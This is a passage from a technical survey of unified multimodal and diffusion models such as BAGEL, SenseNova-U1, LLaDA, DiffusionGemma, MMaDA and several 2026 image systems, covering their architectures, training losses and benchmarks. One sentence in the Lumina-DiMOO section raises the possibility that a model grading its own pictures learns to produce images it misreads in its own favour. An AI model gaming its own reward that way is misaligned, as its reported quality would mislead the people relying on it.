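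In attention, each position multiplies its hidden state by three matrices of weights to get a query q, a key k and a value v. What position i takes in is a weighted average of the values:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query, and the sum runs over every position that i may attend to. BAGEL computes q, k and v with one copy's matrices for text positions and the other's for image patches, but the sum includes both. A patch can therefore compare its query with the prompt's keys and take in the prompt's values. Developers who say that such a model has "shared self-attention" mean that the two copies share this calculation, but not the matrices. Stable Diffusion 3 had a similar arrangement inside its image network, but one half of BAGEL is a language model that can also generate text.

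BAGEL deals with the noise problem by including each training picture in up to three forms, as noised patches, clean patches and SigLIP 2 features. Later text and images can attend to the clean patches and the features but not to the noised patches. For sequences in which the model has to generate several pictures, Deng and colleagues instead noised each picture by a different amount and let it attend to noised versions of the earlier ones. Once BAGEL finishes a picture, it replaces the noised patches in its stored context with clean ones. The drawing copy processes those clean patches too, so it can influence text after a picture.

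Two copies of the weights take twice the memory. To test whether the separation helps, Deng and colleagues compared three designs based on a language model with 1.5 billion weights. One used the same weights for everything, another duplicated only the sub-networks that process each position separately, and BAGEL's design duplicated everything. All three did the same amount of computation per token. BAGEL's design had the lowest image loss by a clear margin, and generally the lowest text loss. Deng and colleagues suggest that the image and text objectives may pull the weights towards different solutions.

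The result could also reflect size, because the duplicated models had about twice as many weights as the fully shared one. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, since the partly duplicated model was nearly as large as BAGEL's design and still did worse. But the test didn't include a shared model of double the size, and it didn't go beyond 1.5 billion weights. The specialised experts in HunyuanImage 3.0 fit the same explanation, and their specialisation emerged during training without being specified in advance.

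Scores for finished models can't isolate the effect of architecture. In *TorchUMM*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models under the same conditions, and BAGEL scored 78.8% on GenEval while the larger Show-o2 model scored 59.9%. But Xie and colleagues list 1.6 billion image-text pairs in BAGEL's training for image generation and 66 million in Show-o2's, so the difference in data may matter more than the architecture.

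Deng and colleagues also considered an even looser design, in which a language model passes a small set of vectors to an external diffusion model. This design trains quickly and can score well, but they objected that everything the language model has computed from a long context must fit into those few vectors. In BAGEL, by contrast, each image patch can use information from every earlier position at every layer. InternVL-U is a recent unified model that keeps a separate component for generating images. *G$^2$TR* (2026) describes it as a multimodal language model with a specialised diffusion head.

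### What NEO-unify removes and what it keeps separate

All the hybrids so far depend on an autoencoder, and most also use a pretrained vision encoder. SenseTime's *NEO-unify*, a design announced in March 2026, uses neither. SenseNova-U1 is a larger model built to this design. Two simple layers turn each block of 32 by 32 pixels into one position in the sequence. Each block has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 × 3 colours), and a hidden state in the smaller version of SenseNova-U1 has 4,096, so this step does not have to discard any information. At the output, a small network predicts the clean picture directly in pixels, and the program uses that prediction to calculate the direction that flow matching needs.

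SenseTime tested how much visual detail survives without an autoencoder. It froze the understanding pathway in a model with 2 billion weights and trained the generation pathway to reconstruct pictures from the frozen pathway's hidden states. The reconstructions scored 31.56 on PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error on which higher is better. The autoencoder from FLUX, a family of image generators, scored 32.65. The SenseTime model's squared error was therefore roughly 30% larger, which is close given that its understanding pathway had not learned to preserve pixels. Apparently, hidden states trained for understanding pictures can retain most of the pictures' visual detail.

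NEO-unify keeps the weights separate. SenseNova-U1 has one stream of layers for text and clean images and another for noised images, with what its paper calls "full parameter decoupling" between them. In the smaller model, each stream has 8.2 billion weights. In the larger one, the stream for text and clean images has 30 billion and the stream for noised images has 8.2 billion. As in BAGEL, the streams interact only through attention.

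Information flow between the two streams is more restricted than in BAGEL. The noised patches can attend to one another and to all the clean inputs before them, but text and clean images can never attend to noised patches. The understanding stream therefore computes exactly what it would if no image were being generated. A finished image can affect later text only if it is fed back into the model as ordinary pixels. SenseTime runs the two streams on separate groups of processors, with one program for text and another for images.

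SenseTime also trained the two streams separately at first. It trained the understanding stream, then froze it and trained the generation stream to generate images from its hidden states. At that stage SenseNova-U1 resembled the classic pipeline with a frozen text encoder, except that the image network could read every layer. SenseTime then trained both streams together for 84,000 steps, with a weight of 0.1 on the text loss and 1.0 on the image loss. Because the generation stream reads the understanding stream, the image loss could now change the weights that process text. SenseTime froze the understanding stream again for the final round of reinforcement learning on pictures, so this round could not change how the model writes.

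Later models in the series use the same approach. SenseTime released SenseNova U1.5 Lite in August, according to TechNode's *SenseTime open-sources 8B multimodal model with native 4K image output* (2026). U1.6 followed in November and can check its first draft against the prompt and generate a corrected version, according to IT之家's *商汤发布并开源 SenseNova U1.6 原生多模态模型，能自己修正图片错误*. Both models have open weights.

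### How much "unified" models share

The word "unified" does not reliably indicate how much a model's components share. A survey, *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), defines the goal as "a single architecture and shared parameters", but its categories include language models with separate diffusion decoders. Xie and colleagues list BAGEL as a native unified model alongside Transfusion, although BAGEL's two halves share no transformer weights. *Accelerating Unified Multimodal Models with Core-Expansion Routing and Unified Computation Scheduling* (2026) more cautiously calls BAGEL's computation "partially shared". Advertised sizes can also mislead, since the "8B" in SenseNova-U1's name counts only one of its two streams.

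*The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026), which uses several of these models to turn hidden states into pictures, groups Show-o2 with HunyuanImage 3.0 as models with one shared transformer, and BAGEL with SenseNova-U1 as models that generate images with a second set of weights. This distinction matters for interpretability. A researcher who studies how the transformer denoises in Show-o2 or HunyuanImage 3.0 is examining weights that also produce text. Studying only the generation stream in SenseNova-U1 means examining a separate image generator, although it is conditioned on the internal states of a language model.

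The table is ordered from the most sharing to the least. The image loss has a weight of λ, and the text loss has a weight of 1. Values of λ aren't comparable between models because the size of the image loss depends on what the network predicts.

| Model | Weights that serve both text and image generation | Image format | Training objective | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfusion, 7 billion (2024) | All but about 4% | Autoencoder patches | Next token and noise, λ = 5 | No release announced |
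| HunyuanImage 3.0, 80 billion (2025) | Whole transformer, with partly specialised experts | Autoencoder patches, plus a vision encoder for input | Next token and diffusion | Yes |
| Show-o2, 1.5 and 7 billion (2025) | Language model, but not the flow head | Autoencoder patches, processed for both meaning and detail | Next token and flow matching, λ = 5, later 1 | Yes |
| BAGEL, 14 billion (2025) | No transformer weights; two copies joined by attention | Autoencoder patches, plus a vision encoder for input | Next token and flow matching, λ = 4 | Yes |
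| SenseNova-U1, 16.4 and 38.2 billion (2026), built on NEO-unify | No transformer weights; two streams joined by attention | Blocks of raw pixels | Next token and flow matching, λ = 10 in joint training | Yes |

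## Generating text by diffusion

The hybrids generate images by denoising but still write text one token at a time. A diffusion language model refines many token positions in parallel, so it does not use next-token prediction even for text. Most of these models produce only text, but a few use the same denoising process for text and images.

Image diffusion adds a little noise to each pixel, which works because a pixel can be slightly brighter or darker, but a word can't be changed slightly in the same way. Early text diffusion models added noise to the vectors that represent tokens, then rounded the denoised vectors to the nearest real token. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), these vectors often drifted far from any real token, so rounding produced unrelated words. Recent large models mostly corrupt the tokens themselves, by blanking them out or swapping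 them for random ones.

### Filling in blanks

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model called LLaDA, with 8 billion weights, to fill in blanks. For each training text, the algorithm picks a number t at random between 0 and 1, then replaces each token with a blank with probability t. The network receives the whole text, blanks included, and returns a probability for every possible token at each blank. It is a normal transformer except that every position can attend to all the others, including later ones. The loss for one text is:

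L = −(1/t) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x̃)

Here x̃ is the text with its blanks, xᵢ is the correct token at position i, and the sum runs over the blanks only. Suppose t is 0.5, three of six tokens are blank, and the network gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The loss is:

−(ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.5) / 0.5 = 1.02 / 0.5 = 2.04

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains that the factor 1/t compensates for the number of blanks, which is about tn in a text of n tokens. With this weighting, the average loss is at least −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model would generate the text, so a low loss guarantees that the model gives real text a high probability. BERT, an older model for analysing text, also learned to fill in blanks, but its training always blanked the same share of tokens. LLaDA's training ranges from a single blank to entirely blank text, which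 lets it generate text from scratch. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes this weighted loss as the standard objective for large models of this type.

### A sentence in three passes

To answer a question, the program adds a row of blanks after the prompt and runs the network several times. Suppose the question is which city is the capital of France, and the program allows six blanks and three passes. In each pass the network predicts a token for every blank. The program keeps the two predictions with the highest probabilities and blanks the rest again, a method Nie and colleagues call low-confidence remasking. With made-up probabilities, the passes might go like this:

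| Pass | Input | Predictions | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | The 0.62, capital 0.55, of 0.54, France 0.52, is 0.53, Paris 0.66 | The, Paris |
| 2 | The □ □ □ □ Paris | capital 0.97, of 0.95, France 0.93, is 0.94 | capital, of |
| 3 | The capital of □ □ Paris | France 0.99, is 0.99 | France, is |

The probabilities in the first pass are low because there are two good six-word answers, "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France". The network gives each position its own probabilities, and a choice at one position can't affect another until the next pass. If the program drew all six tokens at once, it could easily mix the two answers and get "The is of capital is France". Once "The" and "Paris" are filled in, only one of the answers fits, and the remaining words are nearly certain. Using more passes makes such mixtures rarer but takes longer. With six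 passes, the program would fill one blank at a time, as slowly as a normal language model, though not necessarily from left to right.

Text diffusion worked at a useful scale in LLaDA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, LLaDA scored 65.9 before fine-tuning, against 65.4 for Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size, although Llama 3 had trained on 15 trillion tokens and LLaDA on 2.3 trillion. LLaDA did worse on ARC-C, a test of science questions (47.9 against 53.1). Nie and colleagues concluded that abilities such as following instructions come from learning the distribution of text and don't depend on generating it from left to right.

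Their controlled comparison is better evidence for this than the comparison with Llama, because they trained next-token models on the same data. LLaDA's overall results on six tasks improved with computation at about the same rate as those models' results. In an earlier study, Nie and colleagues had estimated that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as next-token training to predict text equally well. They replied that prediction scores are an indirect guide to performance on tasks, and that the diffusion loss only bounds the quantity that next-token training measures exactly.

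### Generating text in blocks

LLaDA has two practical drawbacks. The program has to choose the number of blanks before it starts. It also can't reuse stored results for finished tokens, as it can with a normal language model. Every position attends to later ones, so filling any blank can change the hidden states everywhere.

Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, addressed both problems by dividing the text into blocks. The model generates the blocks from left to right and uses diffusion inside each one:

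p(x) = ∏ₖ p(bₖ | b₁, …, bₖ₋₁)

This is the formula for next-token prediction with blocks bₖ in place of tokens. A position can attend only to its own block and all earlier blocks. Finished blocks no longer change, so the program can store their intermediate results. It can keep adding blocks until the text is complete.

Block size determines where the method falls between next-token prediction and masked diffusion. It should be equivalent to next-token prediction when each block is a single token, and it is plain masked diffusion when the whole text is one block. Arriola and colleagues tested the single-token case and at first got a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts real text) of 25.56, compared with 22.88 for a next-token model. The gap arose because training blanked only half of the tokens on average, so the model learned from half as many predictions in each step. When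 they blanked every token, the perplexity fell to 22.88, the same as the next-token model's.

Generating text in blocks loses some of diffusion's flexibility, though. *Set Diffusion* (2026) points out that each block must be finished before the next can start, and that the model can't fill a gap at an arbitrary place in the text.

### Revising tokens already written

Plain masked diffusion only fills blanks, so if it keeps a wrong token in an early pass, the rest of the text has to fit around the mistake. DiffusionGemma, which Google released with open weights in June 2026, avoids this by corrupting text differently. Its training replaces each token with probability t, drawing the replacement at random from a vocabulary of 262,000. Because the replaced tokens aren't marked, the network has to predict the right token at every position, including those where the token is already correct, and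 the loss covers the whole block.

The program starts with a block of 256 random tokens, which Google calls a canvas. In each pass, the network returns probabilities for every position, and the program uses them to draw a token for each. It ranks the positions by entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one token. Starting with the lowest entropy, it accepts tokens until their entropies add up to about 0.1, then replaces the rest with new random tokens. Tokens that are almost certain are unlikely to conflict with one another, so it is fairly safe to accept many at once. The next pass predicts all 256 positions again, so even accepted tokens can change.

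The network also gets some information about its previous predictions. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) explains that each position receives an average of the vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities in the last pass. If "Paris" had a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.3, both affect the next pass, even if the program has put a random token in that position. The program stops when the average entropy is below 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same in two successive passes, or after 48 passes.

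The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* illustrates revision with the calculation 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9². Both models in the example were told to give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4, the language model Google used to make DiffusionGemma, began with −1, reached −25 in its reasoning and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma's leading answer was also −1 at first, then −15, and finally the correct −25. The whole response took five passes, and because the answer and the reasoning were in the same block, the reasoning could influence the answer before either was final. Google chose this single example, and both models had extended thinking switched off. DiffusionGemma can revise text only within the current block, because the program freezes each block before starting the next.

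Sudoku seems ideal for a model that can revise its output, because a number anywhere in the grid can constrain any other, but DiffusionGemma solved none of the test puzzles until Google fine-tuned it on Sudoku. It then solved 84.4%. Google didn't report results for a fine-tuned Gemma 4, so it is unclear how much diffusion contributed.

### Converting Gemma 4 to diffusion

Google made DiffusionGemma by converting a finished version of Gemma 4, a mixture-of-experts model with 25.2 billion weights, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. The conversion used less than 10% as many training tokens as the original model. It kept the same transformer and added only 7.8 million weights, which process the previous pass's predictions.

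Google first trained the model to restore corrupted blocks, given a clean prompt and clean earlier blocks. Gemma 4 couldn't denoise text before this training, but it soon learned to give good direct answers. Long reasoning took more training because the model tended to get stuck repeating itself at first. Google then combined reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with distillation to reduce the number of passes. This raised the average score on two difficult tests by 10 points and the output from about 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20.

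A typical block takes about 12 denoising passes. One more pass processes the finished block so that the program can store the results:

256 tokens / 13 passes ≈ 20 tokens per pass

On one Nvidia H100 processor, a pass takes 13.56 milliseconds, which gives about 1,500 tokens a second. Gemma 4 produces 204 tokens a second, or 303 with a technique that predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them. A pass over 256 tokens takes only 3.2 times as long as a pass over one, because fetching weights from memory takes much of the time, as it does with image tokens. The advantage disappears at about 32 simultaneous requests, when Gemma 4 can use each fetched weight for many users.

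The number of passes depends on the task. School-level maths problems in GSM8K took about 9 passes per block, and competitive programming problems took about 17. Two or three passes were enough in examples where the output had a rigid format or mostly copied the input.

This faster generation lowers quality. The table gives scores from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* with extended thinking switched on. The same DiffusionGemma weights can still generate one token at a time, and the middle column shows their scores in that mode.

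| Test | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service with tools) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |
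| Tau2 Airline | 69.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 28.1 | 33.8 | 43.0 |

On AIME, DiffusionGemma scores 19.2 points below Gemma 4 when it generates by diffusion, but the same weights recover 15.1 of those points when they generate one token at a time, so most of the ability was evidently still in the weights. On the retail test, generating one token at a time recovers only 3.9 of the 14 lost points, so the conversion itself seems to have caused most of that loss. Response length may also matter, since shorter reasoning often means worse answers. DiffusionGemma's responses average about 4,000 tokens by diffusion and 5,200 one token at a time, compared with 7,200 for Gemma 4. Google also attributes the lower scores to the short conversion and its decision to train for speed.

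DiffusionGemma can generate text by diffusion or autoregressively with the same weights, so it makes little sense to classify it as only one or the other. The method depends on which positions the program lets the model attend to and how the program picks tokens. The adapted version of Emu3.5 also uses both methods, but it denoises image tokens and keeps next-token prediction only for text, whereas DiffusionGemma can use either method for text.

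Gemma 4 had to learn to denoise before it could generate text by diffusion, so the process is more than a setting. But we can infer little about what a model knows from how it generates text. For a researcher, the method mostly determines which hidden states there are to examine. A model that writes one token at a time produces one set per token, while a diffusion model produces a new set for the whole block at every pass.

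DiffusionGemma is not a unified multimodal model. According to Google, it accepts text, images and video but produces only text.

### Mercury and the use of tools

The first fast diffusion language models were commercial. In 2025, Google announced Gemini Diffusion and a startup called Inception released Mercury, both without open weights. Zhao and colleagues noted that most open diffusion models at the time were still slower in practice than autoregressive ones. DiffusionGemma brought the speed of the commercial models to an open model. *Google Introduces DiffusionGemma, Delivering Up To 4x Faster Text Generation* (Chowdhry, 2026) describes it as building on the Gemini Diffusion research.

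Inception followed with Mercury 2 in February 2026. Its chief executive, Stefano Ermon, claimed in *Introducing Mercury 2* that the model generates 1,009 tokens a second on Nvidia's Blackwell processors and has adjustable reasoning and built-in tool use. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports the company's claim that a complete response takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 14.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning. Google's researchers measured Mercury 2 at about 600 tokens a second through a public service with reasoning set to high. The hardware and load may have been different, so this doesn't refute Inception's figure, but it is closer to what an ordinary customer would get.

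Mercury 2 also suggests that diffusion doesn't have to reduce quality as much as it did in DiffusionGemma. In Google's comparison, it scored higher than Gemma 4 on AIME 2026 (91.7) and LiveCodeBench (79.4), but lower on GPQA Diamond (75.2). Inception hasn't disclosed Mercury 2's size, so it could simply be a much larger model.

Inception released Mercury 2.5 in September 2026. *Introducing Mercury 2.5* claims that the model generates 1,107 tokens a second, shows a 40% "increase in intelligence" over Mercury 2 and can make several tool calls in parallel. Inception believes it is the largest diffusion language model yet trained, but rates it as comparable to cost-optimised models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 rather than to the strongest language models.

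Inception argues for using these models in agents because they are fast. An agent may call a model dozens of times for one task, so delays add up. Augment Code, a coding company, uses Mercury to shorten the history of long sessions, choose between models and search for tools. Inception says that switching to Mercury cut the time needed to shorten a history from roughly 150 seconds to 27. These are supporting jobs, and another model may plan the work and write the code.

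Independent agent scores for Mercury are hard to find. Google's comparison leaves Mercury 2's Tau2 results blank, and Inception's written case relies mainly on customers' reports. DiffusionGemma provides better evidence because its Tau2 scores come from tasks in which a model talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to solve the customer's problem. It completed about 70% of the retail and airline tasks but only 28% of the telecom ones. These scores are clearly worse than Gemma 4's, but they show that a model that writes by denoising can carry out a series of actions.

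### One denoising process for text and images

Chameleon and its successors generate images the way language models generate text, whereas MMaDA generates text by a method closer to image diffusion. *MMaDA* (Yang, Tian et al., 2025) starts with LLaDA's 8 billion weights, adds 8,192 image tokens to the vocabulary, and represents each picture with 1,024 of them, as in Liquid. Training blanks out both text and image tokens and uses LLaDA's weighted loss for both, so unlike the hybrids, MMaDA has no separate losses to balance. The whole transformer is shared between text and images.

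The network does the same job for text and images, but the program runs it differently. For text, MMaDA divides 1,024 positions into blocks of 64 and fills two tokens per pass, which takes 512 passes. For an image, it treats all 1,024 tokens as one block and fills about 20 per pass, which takes 50 passes. When Yang and colleagues asked for a detailed description of a painting, the model wrote a full paragraph with blocks but only one short sentence without them. They attribute the short output to the many end-of-text tokens in the fine-tuning data, which the program tends to accept too early if it can fill any position.

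Images seem to tolerate parallel generation much better than text does. When Yang and colleagues cut the number of passes for an image from 1,024 to 15, a score for how well the picture matched the prompt fell only from 32.8 to 31.7. For text they went no lower than 256 passes, where the MMLU score had fallen from 66.9 to 65.7. MMLU is a weak test of parallel text generation because a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which gives the model little chance to contradict itself. Still, their choice of 512 passes for text suggests that it needs more passes than images do. A single wrong word can do more damage to a sentence than a slightly wrong patch of grass does to a picture.

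Because MMaDA learned to fill blanks anywhere, it needs no further training to complete a damaged picture, a sentence with a gap or a partial answer about an image. It can also write text before generating an image. Given the prompt "A famous statue gifted to the United States by France", it first wrote that this was the Statue of Liberty and then generated the picture. Its results were respectable for its time, with 0.63 on GenEval, the same as Transfusion, and 73.4 on GSM8K, slightly above LLaDA's 70.7.

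Xin, Qin and colleagues (2025) built *Lumina-DiMOO*, a similar model that did far better with images. They also started with LLaDA and left its architecture unchanged. They added 8,192 image tokens to its 126,345 text tokens, plus some markers. One marks the end of each row of an image, so that the model can handle different shapes. Lumina-DiMOO scored 0.88 on GenEval. Because MMaDA has almost the same design, its lower score probably reflects its training more than any limit of masked diffusion. Xin and colleagues trained on about 80 million image-text pairs in the first stage alone, and later added editing and other tasks that turn one image into another.

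Xin and colleagues report that Lumina-DiMOO generates images 32 times faster than Lumina-mGPT 2.0, an earlier autoregressive model. Part of that speedup comes from Lumina-DiMOO's tokenizer, which produces a quarter as many tokens for the same picture. Each denoising pass takes more computation than a pass in an autoregressive model, because tokens attend in both directions and the program can't reuse stored results exactly. But they found that the most confident tokens barely change between passes, so the program can reuse their old results as an approximation, which roughly doubles the speed again.

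Because Lumina-DiMOO can both draw pictures and answer questions about them, Xin and colleagues could train it on its own judgements. The model generated several pictures for a prompt, then answered multiple-choice questions about each one, such as what colour an object was. Pictures that led to more correct answers counted for more in training, which improved both the drawing and the answering. This raised the model's GenEval score from 0.88 to 0.91, but the training prompts resembled GenEval's own, so the gain may be smaller on other requests. A model that grades its own pictures could also learn to make pictures that it misreads in its own favour. GenEval uses a separate object detector, so the higher score is some evidence that the pictures improved.

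## Image generators that reason, use tools and act

HunyuanImage 3.0 and MMaDA can both reason in text before they draw. Commercial image generators now also search the web, run code and redo drafts that came out wrong. Some robots run on networks that learned to generate video. As with MOSS-Image, though, a whole product can reason and act while the network that draws its pictures does neither.

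Image generation can be part of an agentic system, one that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, in three ways:

- An agent calls an image model as a tool, as ChatGPT once did with DALL·E 3.
- One model plans in text and then draws with the same weights.
- A model's generated images, or its predictions of what will happen next, guide its actions.

A user who asks for a poster and sees a log of searches, plans and corrections often can't tell whether one network is doing everything or a language model is sending requests to a separate image network. The difference matters for interpretability. If the image network is only a tool, the language model makes the decisions, and studying the image network would reveal little about them.

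### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o in 2025. In *Jetzt neu*, the German edition of the announcement, OpenAI describes GPT-4o as natively multimodal and says it can use all the text and pictures in a chat as context for the next picture. OpenAI is in effect saying that one model both writes and draws, but it gave no figures for how many weights the two jobs share.

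One of the demonstration pictures shows a woman writing on a whiteboard. The board has a proposal to model text, pixels and sound with "one big autoregressive transformer", and a diagram of tokens passing through a transformer and then a diffusion model to become pixels. Manzano works in much the same way. The words on the board come from a prompt that OpenAI used to demonstrate the model's handwriting, so they may hint at how GPT-4o works but don't document it.

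OpenAI has been less forthcoming since. When it launched ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, it called the model a "generalist model" and declined to say whether it used diffusion, autoregressive generation or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. A thinking mode for paying customers plans the composition, searches the web, checks the output and can produce up to eight consistent pictures from one prompt. The Next Web reports that the model integrates OpenAI's O-series reasoning architecture, which could mean a single network or a language model that passes its plan to an image network.

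The prices don't settle the matter either. OpenAI charges $30 per million image output tokens, which sounds like next-token prediction. At the prices listed in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*, a high-quality picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels costs $0.211, which works out at:

0.211 / 30 × 1,000,000 ≈ 7,000 tokens

But a picture of 1024 by 1536 pixels, which is 50% larger, costs only $0.165, or 5,500 tokens. If each token represented a patch of fixed size, the larger picture would need more tokens, so the billed tokens may be little more than an accounting unit.

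OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which accompanied the September 2026 version, describes a language model that checks each request before the program passes it to the image model, and another model that inspects whatever goes into and comes out of what OpenAI calls "the image generation tool". This describes the safety system, so the image model could still share weights with a GPT language model. In operation, though, the image model appears to be a component with its own name and inputs.

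OpenAI also concluded that its image models pose no meaningful risk of AI self-improvement, because they can't create and run code in a way that would enable it. This conclusion depends on assessing the image model separately from the products that contain it. According to *Introducing gpt-image-2*, OpenAI had already offered the previous version inside Codex, its coding agent, which writes and runs code. Codex can use the image model to generate a picture of a user interface, then write the code for that interface. If the image model is just a tool there, OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable, and the relevant risk assessment is the language model's.

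For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI adapted tests designed for language models. It prompted the image model to generate a picture containing its written reasoning and a final answer, then graded only the answer. Neither version of Images 2.5 reached the company's "High" threshold for dangerous capability in either field, but the system card gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close they came. As a precaution, OpenAI still applied the biological safeguards it uses for High-capability models. It evidently took seriously the possibility that an image model has dangerous knowledge and can reason with it in pictures.

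Images 2.6 followed on November 4, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). It gives developers a "complexity" setting that controls how much the model plans a scene before generating it. Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) explains that this is separate from the quality setting, which governs detail, and that OpenAI recommends low complexity for most edits. The model makes animations by drawing sequential frames that play in a loop. Developers can thus adjust planning much as they adjust a language model's reasoning effort, but outsiders still don't know whether the same weights do the planning and the drawing. This is a large gap, given that people make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, up from the 3 billion given in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

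### Muse Image and its habit of revising

Meta released Muse Image in July 2026. In *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), Meta writes that the model "operates as an agent" instead of mapping prompts directly to images, and the published logs support this. Asked for a conference scene with a QR code, the system ran a program to make the code, opened the file to check that it would scan and drew the scene around it. It then redrew the woman in the picture so that she looked at her phone rather than at the QR code. In another example, the system found and corrected a missing division slash in the formula n(n + 1)/2 on a draft magazine page.

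Meta says this self-correction emerged during reinforcement learning, without being designed, because revised pictures were better and so earned more reward. A model tries many sequences of reasoning, tool calls and drafts, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring sequences more likely. If checking a draft tends to improve the final picture, the model will check more often, even though checking itself earns no reward. The evidence is Meta's own account and an internal comparison, and a model that had already learned from text to check its work may have needed little extra training. Still, it is an example of a reward for better pictures producing agentic behaviour.

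Muse Image also does better when it has more computation to spend on a request. People's preference ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount:

rating ≈ a + b · log(computation)

So each doubling adds about the same number of points. Generating several pictures and keeping the best helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off. Using the same computation for reasoning scaled considerably better. Meta finds that quality depends on the total number of text tokens for reasoning and "visual tokens" for drawing.

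It is unknown whether Muse Image writes and draws with shared weights. Its single budget for text and visual tokens might suggest one network, but in one of the logs the system drafts "the exact prompt for the image generator", which sounds much more like a tool call. Deutscher (2026), in *Meta launches image generation model with coding, search capabilities*, also reports that Muse Image uses Muse Spark, Meta's language model, for jobs beyond its own coding ability. Whether the weights are shared affects what the reinforcement learning did. If it changed a shared network, rewards for pictures altered weights that also write text. If it changed only a language model, the image network may be an ordinary generator that the language model has learned to use well.

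### Uni-1, Rho-1 and planning in the same model

Luma AI's Uni-1 is closer to being one model that both plans and draws. The Decoder's *Luma AI's Uni-1 could be the first real challenger* (2026) reports that it is an autoregressive transformer that processes text and images in the same pipeline, and that Luma says it can reason both before and during generation. By Luma's figures, it scored 0.51 on RISEBench, a test of image edits that require causal, spatial, temporal or logical reasoning, narrowly ahead of the other models listed. The evidence for the shared design is a press report of the developer's claims. The Decoder also tested the model through a Luma image agent rather than directly, so the agent may have contributed to the good picture it got.

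Reka released a preview of a 19-billion-weight model in October. Its *Rho-1* (2026) criticises systems in which a central model delegates to specialists, because each specialist sees only a narrow request. Rho-1 instead puts text, vision and robot actions in one context. In a recorded session, a user asked it to draw a lighthouse, put a box around it, animate the picture, add a snowstorm to the video and explain what had changed. Reka says the session involved "no tool call and no second model".

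The accompanying diagram shows an understanding stream and a generation stream, each with its own stack of blocks, joined by shared attention. One stream ends in next-token prediction and the other in denoising. If the diagram is literal, Rho-1 has the same arrangement as BAGEL, in which the two streams share no transformer weights. It would then be one model in that everything stays in one context, but it would use different weights to plan a picture and to draw it.

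Rho-1 wrote a plan for each shot before rendering it, but the user chose all five steps. Its reasoning about its own output wasn't entirely reliable. Before answering the last question, it described the first video as sunny "with falling snow", though its final answer left out the snow.

Current unified models are generally poor planners. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models? (2026)* compared how well models solve mazes and other puzzles when reasoning in text. Google's Nano Banana 2 solved 35% of one set of mazes and none in two harder sets, while GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, solved 100%, 83.3% and 74%. OmniGen2, an open unified model, solved none of the puzzles. The researchers had to call unified models again by hand at each step to get them to alternate between writing and drawing. A model that writes a plan before it draws may therefore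 have very little ability to plan.

| System | What it does besides drawing | Do writing and drawing share weights? |
|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (2025) | Writes out its reasoning and a fuller description | Documented: yes, with partly specialised experts |
| GPT-4o image generation (2025) | Uses the text and images in the chat | OpenAI says one model does both; extent unknown |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 to 2.6 (2026) | Plans; 2.0's thinking mode also searches the web and checks its output | Unknown |
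| Muse Image (2026) | Searches, runs code, revises its pictures | Unknown |
| Uni-1 (2026) | Reasons before and during generation | Reported by the press: yes |
| Rho-1 (2026) | Plans shots and answers questions about its output | Documented as one model, but the diagram shows separate streams |

### Dedicated generators are still current

Not every developer is moving towards unified models. Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 in July 2026 as a flow-matching model for images, video and sound. It takes text as input, but Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) doesn't list text output among its capabilities. In the company's preliminary tests with ten-second clips, people preferred FLUX 3 to Runway Gen-4.5 in 77% of comparisons and to Gemini Omni Flash, a current Google model, in 52%, which is close to a tie. FLUX 3 can make longer films through what the company calls "agentic chaining" of clips,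 which sounds like a program that calls the generator repeatedly.

Alibaba's Qwen-Image is another line of dedicated image generators. The original model pairs a diffusion transformer with a Qwen language model that reads the prompt, as in the classic pipeline. Luma still included the successor, Qwen-Image-2, among Uni-1's competitors in March 2026. So a new image generator may well be unable to write, and a researcher has to check each model's design.

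One might expect dedicated generators to be the least agentic of all. But FLUX 3 also controls robots.

### Predicted pictures as plans for robots

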